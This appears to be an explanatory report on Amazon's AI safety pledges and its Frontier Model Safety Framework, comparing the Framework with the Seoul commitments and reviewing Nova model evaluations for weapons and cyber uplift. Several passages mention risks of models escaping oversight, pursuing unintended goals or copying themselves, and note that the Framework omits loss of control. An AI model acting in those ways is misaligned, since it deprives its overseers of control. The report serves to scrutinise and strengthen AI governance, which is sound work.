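# Amazon's AI safety commitments: the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul pledges of 2024 and its Frontier Model Safety Framework

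## What did Amazon promise in 2023 and 2024, and to whom?

Amazon develops its own large AI models, called Titan at first and Nova since December 2024, and sells access to them through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies made the White House Commitments, eight safety pledges to the Biden administration. In May 2024, it and fifteen other companies made the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The Seoul Commitments required each company to publish its own safety policy, and Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework (the Framework) in February 2025.

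A few terms recur in all these documents. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its protections, so the pledges treat theft of weights as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Red teaming is testing by people who deliberately try to make a system do harm or fail.

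A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels. Neither set of pledges provides for a fine, an inspector or any other consequence if a company breaks its word. On the day of the White House announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some pledges called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. VentureBeat reported in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that the commitments were not enforceable. The only pressure to comply comes from reputation and perhaps from consumer-protection law, since US regulators can act against companies that deceive the public about their products.

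### The White House Commitments

President Biden announced the pledges at the White House on 21 July 2023. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), identifies Amazon's representative as Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS. The attendance list that the White House gave to reporters also names him (American Presidency Project, 2023).

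The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to:

1. Red-team their models, with independent experts as well as their own staff, for every major public release. The testers must look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at cyberattacks, at the use of tools and control of physical systems, at the ability of a model to copy itself, and at bias.
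2. Share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum for common standards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. Only staff who need the weights for their job get access, and the company runs a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Give outsiders a reason to report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
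5. Build watermarks or similar markers into AI-generated audio and images, along with tools to check whether a piece of content came from the company's system.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limits, its effects on fairness and bias, and the safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
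8. Develop frontier AI that helps with large problems, for example climate change and early cancer detection.

Amazon published its own statement the same day. It listed the eight headings, with small changes of wording and order, but left out the detail beneath them, including the sixth pledge's call for a report on each significant release and the second's call for membership of a forum. In the opening sentence, Amazon joins the others "to commit", but the language after that is weaker. Amazon "welcomes" and "supports" the commitments and describes them as aligned with its existing approach. Much of the rest advertises products, including the coding assistant CodeWhisperer and the content filters in Titan.

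### Which models the pledges cover

In the White House fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reprints as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing their AI systems before release, with no exceptions. The text they agreed to is narrower, because pledges that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

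Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's analysis, concluded that the pledges would apply only to the next generation of models. So when Amazon signed, the pledges on red teaming, model weights, bug bounties, watermarks and public reports did not cover its existing Titan models. The other three pledges, on sharing information, research and society's problems, have no such limit and applied immediately.

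The scope then depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level that summer, and any later model that exceeds it is permanently covered. If it means the time of each model's release, a model is covered only if it outperforms everything else on the market at that time. Nova models have generally trailed the leading models of their time, so under the second reading, five of the eight pledges might never have applied to any model Amazon released.

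The fixed reading seems better, because a list of named models makes little sense except as a marker of a particular moment. Amazon also said in July 2023 that the pledges concern future models "more powerful than any currently released foundation models". On that reading, the pledges cover the larger Nova models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, the company's own risk assessment of the largest first-generation Nova model, describes it as "frontier-scale". In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, Amazon writes that Nova models "deliver frontier intelligence". Given these descriptions, Amazon would find it hard to argue that its models fall short of the 2023 frontier, though it might still try for the smallest ones.

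Two months later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of commitments, with a different scope clause. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the ...". Amazon signed in July, and nothing in the September text replaces the earlier clause for the first seven companies. If the September clause did apply to Amazon, the baseline in 2023 would have been Titan, a much lower bar than GPT-4, and every Nova model stronger than Titan would be covered. If this baseline also moves as Amazon releases stronger models, each new flagship would be covered, but a cheaper model released after it might not be. Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, would be covered only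 if it were stronger than Nova Premier.

In both versions, the companies intend the pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". By those terms, the pledges survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. They never depended on the order, which Biden signed three months after the companies made their pledges. Revoking it removed one step towards the regulation that was supposed to replace the pledges. The clause does not specify whose regulations would end them, so a company could point to the European Union's AI Act and argue that they have lapsed. Amazon left its statement of support on its website after the revocation. The Biden administration, the other party to the pledges, had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it is no longer in office and its text is now on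 an archived website.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Amazon Web Services but gives only organisations. A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), lists Selipsky among the industry leaders who attended.

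On the second day, AWS joined nine other AI developers and a group of governments in a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after deployment. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented this as the end of a period when only the companies tested their models. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", he said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. But most of the statement's concrete plans are for the governments to carry out, and no company undertook to hand over any particular model.

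Amazon's written answers to the British government are more informative. The government had asked leading developers about their safety policies, and a minister's answer in the UK Parliament lists Amazon among seven that published a response before the summit. Amazon's response, which AGORA reprints in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), deals largely with AWS products and security practices. The government's first substantive question was about what it called responsible capability scaling. It asked how the company decides whether to develop and deploy more capable models, and under what conditions the company would consider it unsafe to continue.

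Amazon gave no such conditions. It replied that measuring the capabilities of frontier models was "an evolving science" and described how it assesses them. Its staff analyse how people will use a model, work out possible threats and red-team it. They then ask whether the model makes harm more likely or more severe than it would be if a malicious actor had only internet access. Amazon wrote that Titan posed no added safety risk by that test. For future models, it wanted an agreed definition of a "capability", a better account of how capability relates to risk, and provable ways to constrain what a model does. All of this was reasonable in 2023, when nobody had good answers, but it is a list of research problems, not a policy for when to stop. The Framework later used the comparison with freely available resources as its measure of dangerous "uplift".

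Other answers describe what Amazon was already doing. Outside vendors took part in red teaming, the company's usual access controls protected Titan's weights, and its existing channels for reporting security bugs would also accept reports about AI. Amazon had less to report on watermarks and wrote that it was "actively exploring" them.

In the first half of 2024, Amazon joined the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for evaluating models, and promised the institute $5 million in computing credits to develop evaluation tools. This was one of the few pledges of these years with a number in it. In May, Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the kind of forum that the second White House pledge calls for. According to the forum, new members had to show that they were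 "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models" and had a record of building in safety measures. Amazon therefore had to present itself as a frontier developer, or at least as working toward becoming one, which matters for the argument about scope.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced the more demanding text, the Seoul Commitments. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that 16 companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

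David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, said the company was "proud to endorse" the commitments, which he called the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. He agreed that companies should be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models. He did not mention the central provisions of the text, which concern thresholds and halting development.

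That text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. The first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks, takes up five of the eight:

- Commitment I: assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment takes in the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
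- Commitment II: set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and monitor how close a model comes to them. Companies should take input from trusted actors such as their home governments, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable risk.
- Commitment III: explain which safety and security measures will keep risks within the thresholds.
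- Commitment IV: lay down in advance what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may carry on only if it assesses that the remaining risk stays below the line. In the extreme, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Commitment V: keep investing in better ways of doing all this.

The second outcome, accountability, has a single commitment (VI), which requires internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources. The third outcome, transparency, has two. Under commitment VII, companies report publicly on how they carry out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also share more detail privately with trusted actors, including governments. Under commitment VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their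 models and their compliance.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its testers find that a new model can do this, so the company adds filters and further training, then tests again. If the testers can no longer get the dangerous help with any reliability, and the company judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may release the model. If no safeguards work, the company has promised to stop developing the model as well as not to release it. The promise covers development because a dangerous model can leak or be stolen even if the company never sells it. The Framework's central promise, by contrast, is about deployment.

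Under this pledge, crossing a risk threshold triggers safeguards, and development halts only if those safeguards fail. The trade site AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* slightly overstated this when it described a pledge to "kill development" of models that cross a threshold. It added that the pledge carries no legal weight. The larger weakness is that each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has stayed below it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

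Under the preamble to the Seoul pledges, each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France, and to explain publicly any later change in its approach. The preamble also condenses all eight White House pledges into a list of "current best practices" that the companies will implement. Amazon therefore accepted the substance of the 2023 pledges again, in an agreement that the US government could not revoke, whatever the standing of the 2023 document after the change of administration.

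The Seoul pledges also have a problem of scope. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this would exempt any company whose models are slightly less capable than the best. Amazon has not used this exemption; it states in its OECD entry that it evaluates Nova models against its Framework's thresholds.

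### Paris, February 2025

The French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, no longer had "safety" in its title, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a think tank's briefing, describes a shift of focus towards AI adoption. Amazon was not prominent there. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary from a US-India business group, lists the heads of OpenAI and Google and the president of Microsoft among those present but nobody from Amazon, though it gives only a selection. ENS-PSL's *Christian Troncoso*, from a Paris university, lists an Amazon policy official of that name as a speaker at a conference session on harmonising AI safety frameworks on 11 February, the summit's second day.

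At the 2025 Paris summit, Amazon presented the Framework it had promised in Seoul. In it, Amazon cites the "Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments" as its reason for writing the document, thanks the evaluation nonprofit METR for comments during drafting, and promises not to deploy frontier models that exceed its risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". Amazon has since treated this as a separate commitment. In its assessment of Nova Premier, it declares the model safe for release under "our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit", although the French hosts had dropped "safety" from the summit's name.

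## What does Amazon's safety framework require, and does it meet the Seoul commitments?

The Framework has five pages of policy and a three-page appendix on AWS security. It requires Amazon to test every frontier model it develops for three dangerous abilities, and not to release a model that has one of them until safeguards work. These requirements cover most of what Amazon agreed to in Seoul. The main gap is that the Framework leaves out the Seoul promise to stop developing a model if its risks can't be controlled.

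### The three thresholds

Amazon calls each dangerous ability a Critical Capability Threshold. A model reaches one if it can do any of the following:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a person without expertise "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".
- Offensive cyber operations: let "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, find "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate the work of developing and exploiting them.
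- Automated AI R&D: replace human researchers and run the whole process of researching, building and deploying frontier models, where those models would pose severe risks of their own, for instance by speeding up work on CBRN weapons.

The first two also require "material uplift", which means help beyond what the person could get from public research or existing tools such as internet search.

The CBRN threshold is high because a model must meet all of its conditions. A model that takes a novice most of the way to a weapon does not reach it, and neither does one that gives a trained virologist a large advantage. Some other companies also count help to experts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes Microsoft's policy, which rates a model as high risk if it meaningfully helps someone with a PhD develop a novel CBRN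 threat.

Uplift also depends on what one compares the model with. OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Amazon gives no date, so its threshold could rise as other companies release better models. If a rival's free chatbot counts as an existing tool, a new Amazon model with the same dangerous knowledge might provide no uplift.

The cyber threshold is lower, and a strong coding model will probably reach it first, since finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it. The R&D threshold is by far the highest. A model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research and left the rest to people would fall short of it. Most companies track a threat that METR describes as AI speeding up AI development by automating research at the level of a human expert. A model could do that long before it had replaced every researcher.

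### From training to launch

Suppose Amazon is training a model that turns out to be very good at security work. The Framework requires tests during training as well as before deployment, so the first signs of this ability may appear during training. The relevant tests at this stage are maximal capability evaluations, which measure the most the model can do in a dangerous domain, before anyone judges the safeguards. Amazon lists three methods for these evaluations.

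Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that software grades. Amazon uses public ones and private ones that it writes with experts. Benchmarks make it easy to repeat tests and compare models. The imaginary model solves nearly all the hacking exercises, but this is weak evidence that it can find new vulnerabilities, because the exercises have known answers.

Expert red teaming is a more realistic test. Amazon's own specialists, hired firms and academics probe the model to see what they can get it to do. Here they use it to search widely used software for flaws, and it finds two that nobody has reported.

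An uplift study is a controlled trial that compares how well people do a dangerous task with the model and without it. Suppose forty people with undergraduate-level knowledge take part, twenty with the model and twenty with only the internet and ordinary tools. If thirteen people in the first group find and exploit a new flaw, against three in the second, that is almost certainly material uplift. If the result were six against three, someone at Amazon would have to decide, because the Framework gives no figure for material uplift. Amazon accepts that one evaluation will rarely be enough, but it gives no rule for weighing results that conflict.

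Evaluators who conclude that the model has crossed the threshold must tell the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership", which the Framework does not define, then reviews the safeguards plan and must approve it before deployment. Nobody outside the company takes part in the decision, and the senior vice president has an interest in seeing the model launch.

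The safeguards include safety measures and security measures. Safety measures are meant to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. Amazon can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, and make the model harder to corrupt through customers' fine-tuning (further training on their own data). Security measures protect the model weights and the filters from theft and tampering. Most of the security measures Amazon describes are existing AWS practices, such as encryption, hardware login keys, background checks, and two-person rules for sensitive operations. The appendix presents these as a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" still in development, but does not specify what extra protection a model would get for crossing a threshold.

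Testers then carry out the safeguards evaluation, attacking the protected model to find out whether a malicious person could still reliably get the dangerous help. If so, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that work. If not, senior leadership reviews the results and decides whether to deploy it. At launch, Amazon publishes information about the evaluation in the model's documentation, though the Framework does not specify how much. Because this duty applies only at launch, the public would not learn of a model that crossed the threshold but stayed inside the company. After release, Amazon tests the model again before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable.

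This procedure suits a model that runs on Amazon's own servers. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run on their own hardware and customise. If the imaginary model were released that way, users could leave out the filters, and protecting the weights from theft would serve no purpose. Only the safeguards trained into the model would remain, and Amazon could not recall the model if they failed. The Framework has no separate rules for open-weight releases. An honest safeguards evaluation would have to assume that attackers will try to train the protections away, which makes the test much harder to pass.

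### Clause by clause

The table sets the Framework against the eight Seoul Commitments, as AGORA reproduces them.

| Seoul Commitment | What the Framework provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the model's life | Tests during training, before deployment and before major updates | Yes |
| II. Set thresholds, explain them, monitor how close a model comes | Three thresholds; no account of how Amazon chose them; no promise to track how near a model is | Partly |
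| III. Explain the safeguards | A list of safety and security measures, largely existing practice | Yes |
| IV. Lay down a process for a model that reaches a threshold, including a halt to development | A detailed process for deployment, none for halting development | Partly |
| V. Keep investing in better methods | Research grants, industry forums, a network of red teamers | Yes |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Named recipients for reports; approval by senior leadership; nothing on resources | Mostly |
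| VII. Report publicly, and share more with governments in private | Publication at launch; general information sharing, but no promise to give governments test results | Partly |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Outside red teamers, and METR's comments on the draft; nothing on who checks compliance | Partly |

METR looked for nine common elements in twelve companies' AI safety policies and found eight in Amazon's, a respectable result by industry standards. Those eight included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it, which only seven companies made. Amazon's policy lacked conditions for halting development. Eight companies had set such conditions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Cohere, Naver and xAI also lacked them. The count dates from December 2025, and some of the policies have changed since.

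### Developing and deploying

Amazon's own staff read the Framework narrowly. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* lists the consequence of crossing a threshold as more safeguards or a pause in deployment.

There is a decent case for this wording. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is itself development, so a rule that stopped all work at the threshold would also stop work on making the model safer. For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, most of the danger begins when outsiders get access. A promise about deployment is also easier to verify, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but hardly anyone outside Amazon could tell whether a training run had stopped. The Framework also cites Amazon's endorsement of the Seoul Commitments, so the company can say that the broader promise still applies.

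The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems, because the Seoul promise to stop applies only when no safeguards work, which leaves room to fix inadequate ones. The last argument is also weaker than it seems, because Commitment IV calls for explicit processes covering further development, and a promise made elsewhere doesn't provide them.

The omission matters most for the automated R&D threshold. A model that could do all of a laboratory's research would be most useful, and most dangerous, inside the laboratory. Amazon could withhold such a model from its customers and use it to build a successor without violating the Framework. In some sentences of the Framework, Amazon promises only that it "will not deploy" the model, and it might argue that this covers deployment to its own staff. But the overview refers to models "publicly deployed" and the governance section to models "publicly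 released", so "deploy" more naturally means public deployment.

The Seoul Commitments are not much better than the Framework on internal use as such. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the summit, calls it "sad to see nothing on internal deployment", because much of the risk may come from companies using AI to develop AI. Amazon's silence about internal use is therefore a weakness of the Framework, but probably not by itself a breach of the Seoul Commitments. The Framework's lack of any provision for halting development is harder to excuse.

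### Numbers, outside checks and loss of control

The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. The thresholds need not be numerical, but it must be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare two approaches. A capability threshold, like Amazon's, describes what a model must not be able to do. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

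Amazon has taken only the second of those steps. It does not say what level of risk it means by words like "material" and "reliably", so an outsider with the full test results still could not tell for certain whether a model had crossed the threshold. The same is true of most companies, though METR identifies Magic and xAI as exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft openly defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility while the science is young. That argument is fair for benchmark scores, which can go out of date within months, but less convincing for uplift studies, where Amazon could say in advance what size of effect it would treat as material.

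Vague thresholds would matter less if someone independent applied them. Amazon does use outside experts, but its OECD entry says it does so "where appropriate", and Amazon decides when that is. The Framework does not make any outsider responsible for confirming that the company followed its own procedure. A company could satisfy Commitment VIII by stating that no outsider does this, but the Framework does not say whether any outsider does.

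The thresholds also leave out loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes or escapes oversight. Two of the three cover misuse by people. The third, on automated R&D, comes closer to loss of control, but the Framework justifies it by the CBRN, cyber and other severe risks of the resulting models. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind covers misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), Naver and xAI cover loss of control, and Magic covers models that copy themselves and spread. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists looked much like Amazon's. The Seoul text refers only to "severe risks", so Amazon's omission does not clearly break that commitment. The omission fits less well with the first White House pledge, under which red teamers are to examine whether a model can copy itself.

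### Which models fall under the Framework

The Framework applies to frontier models "developed by Amazon", which includes the Nova family and Ergo if they count as frontier models. It does not define "frontier model", so Amazon decides which of its models qualify.

Amazon's framework does not apply to other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, that Amazon sells through Bedrock, the AWS service for renting access to AI models. Each developer's own policy governs the testing of those models, so a customer may find that Amazon's thresholds apply to only some of the models in the catalogue. In its statement on the subject, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS stresses Bedrock's security, privacy and protection of model weights, and says that customers want new models as soon as possible after release.

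### Revisions since February 2025

Amazon promised to revisit the Framework at least once a year and to update it "as necessary", so the first review was due by February 2026. As of December 2026, Amazon does not seem to have published a revised version. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents as of December 2025, marks updates to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none to Amazon's. A month later, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, still referred to the document from the Paris summit.

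Amazon may have held the review and found nothing to change, which its promise allows. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It adds that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

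### What the law now adds

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers. According to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

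California's frontier AI law may well cover Amazon, but nobody outside the company can be sure. Amazon takes in more than $500 million every day, so the uncertainty is about the law's computing test, and there seems to be no public figure that settles it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that few models met that test in October 2025. Training runs have grown since then, and a run that Amazon has started but not finished would count.

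If it does, Amazon must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and breaking a promise in that framework can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million. Amazon also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If Amazon materially changes the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

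The 2025 Framework would need additions to meet the law's terms. A large frontier developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer cannot measure its model's uplift against what a rival's chatbot already provides. The law mainly requires disclosure. A developer must explain its approach, but the law sets no standard for how good that approach must be, and lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

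Amazon's position is clearer in Europe, where it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the company was among the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists it as a signatory. The code is voluntary, but signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so Amazon's larger models are more likely to exceed it.

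Amazon has legal duties to test, safeguard and secure those models, and these duties go beyond the Framework. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to assess loss of control as well as CBRN and cyber risks, and to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework of their own. Amazon may therefore have given European regulators a fuller document than the one it has published. The code also requires measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Amazon's published Framework has a single tier for each danger, so if a model crossed the cyber threshold, Amazon would have to define a higher tier.

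## How has Amazon tested its own models under the framework?

Amazon has published two evaluations under the Framework, one of Nova Premier in July 2025 and one of Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. In both, it concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and safe to release. The tests on CBRN weapons were much better in the second evaluation, which replaced a small scoring exercise with a large trial involving human participants. The most awkward result also came from that trial, in which the model gave novices meaningful help with one of the four kinds of weapon. No such evaluation has been found for Ergo, the open-weight model of December 2026.

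### Benchmark scores

The scores below come from Krishna and colleagues, who compared Nova 2.0 Lite with Nova Premier and with the older Nova Pro.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemical weapons | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Spotting the fix for an error in a lab procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
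| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in lab protocols, with open answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology lab work | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | 40 practice hacking challenges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | The same challenges, broken into steps | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The virology result is the most striking, because both of the newer models beat expert virologists, who average 22.1% on that test even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues cite the experts' score to show how hard the test is but don't comment on their model exceeding it. The test covers troubleshooting, a kind of practical knowledge that novices lack, though a good score doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through real lab work. Premier's score on this test appeared nine months after its launch, in the report on Lite rather than in Premier's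 own report.

Amazon doesn't say what score on any of these benchmarks would count as a warning. In both reports, it describes the results on hazardous knowledge as typical of frontier models, which is weak reassurance because other companies' models may be dangerous too.

### The weapons tests

To test Premier, the outside firm Nemesys Insights chose 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer blind. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, the model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

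This exercise couldn't measure uplift because nobody attempted tasks, either with the model or without it. The experts also didn't look at any chemical, radiological or nuclear prompts. Amazon called the analysis limited and exploratory and promised more rigorous tests for later models.

Amazon kept that promise with Nova 2.0 Lite. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study placed the model below "the overall CBRN threshold" but found a meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of people's plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its safety filters and its monitoring of the relevant topics. Krishna and colleagues describe all this in a single paragraph and don't report the group sizes or the size of the effect.

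A later paper by Amazon and Nemesys staff, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), probably describes the same study. It reports a pre-release trial of an unnamed model, with the same partners, four domains and radiological finding. However, its count of 527 red teams does not match the number of participants in the earlier account, so the link remains an inference.

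The trial worked as follows. The organisers recruited people with a little relevant education, typically at least one college course in the field but no completed degree. They asked them to write attack plans for fictional scenarios and divided them into three groups:

- The control group planned for one day with an ordinary search engine and no model.
- The treatment group planned for one day with the model.
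- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then revised the same plans with it on the second.

Comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without the model shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. The crossover group shows whether it helps them improve a plan they already have. Experts rated each plan four to six times, without knowing whether the model had contributed to it. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so every figure for the chance of success is an expert's estimate.

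Gupta and colleagues also put numbers on the Framework's vague terms. Uplift is "material" if the model raises at least one rating by 10% or more of its scale, the difference is statistically significant, and this holds for both new and revised plans. Instruction is "expert-level" if experts grade at least a tenth of the sample as expert-level. For "reliably", they compare a plan's estimated chance of success with the success rate of real past plots. A model crosses the threshold only if it meets all the criteria, including one on whether it gives practical instructions.

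The model met the expert-level criterion in every domain, with shares from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical ones. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain. There, the experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 23%, against a threshold of 7%, and the average chance of mass casualties at 21%, against a threshold of 2%.

### Did the model cross the CBRN threshold?

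Under the rule that Gupta and colleagues set out, the model seems to cross the threshold for radiological weapons, because their summary marks every criterion in that domain as met. Yet they describe the overall result as "below threshold", with the radiological part slightly above it. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2.0 Lite's result in much the same way.

The word "overall" is a problem because the Framework's threshold concerns help with "a CBRN weapon". A model that gave a novice reliable help with one kind of weapon would meet it, even if it were bad at helping with the other three.

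Amazon has a reasonable defence, because a plan with a 23% chance of working is not reliable in the ordinary sense of the word. The radiological bar is low because only 3 of the 42 past plots in the historical data led to the use of a weapon. The same 23% would have fallen short of the bars for biological weapons (26%) and chemical weapons (55%). The uplift itself is also in some doubt, because the rule requires an effect on both new and revised plans, and the discussion of the radiological result mentions only new ones.

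So the case was probably borderline. But Gupta and colleagues stress that evaluators should set their criteria in advance so that nobody can explain away an inconvenient result later, and averaging across the four domains comes close to doing that. If this was Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon should have reported that the unmitigated model met the criteria in one domain and that the company then fixed the problem.

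The fix looks sound. Gupta and colleagues report that developers added training data aimed at the radiological weakness and updated the content filters, and that the model fell below the criteria when the test was repeated. The Framework requires much the same of a model that crosses a threshold. Whether the original result counts as a crossing still matters, because only a crossing triggers the Framework's reports to senior executives and their approval of the safeguards plan. Outsiders can't tell whether executives received such reports or approved a plan in this case.

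The 10% rule is the first figure Amazon staff have published for "material" uplift. It comes from a research paper, not the Framework, so Amazon could use a different figure next time. The rule's baseline is an ordinary search engine, so the threshold does not rise as rivals' chatbots improve.

### Cyberattacks

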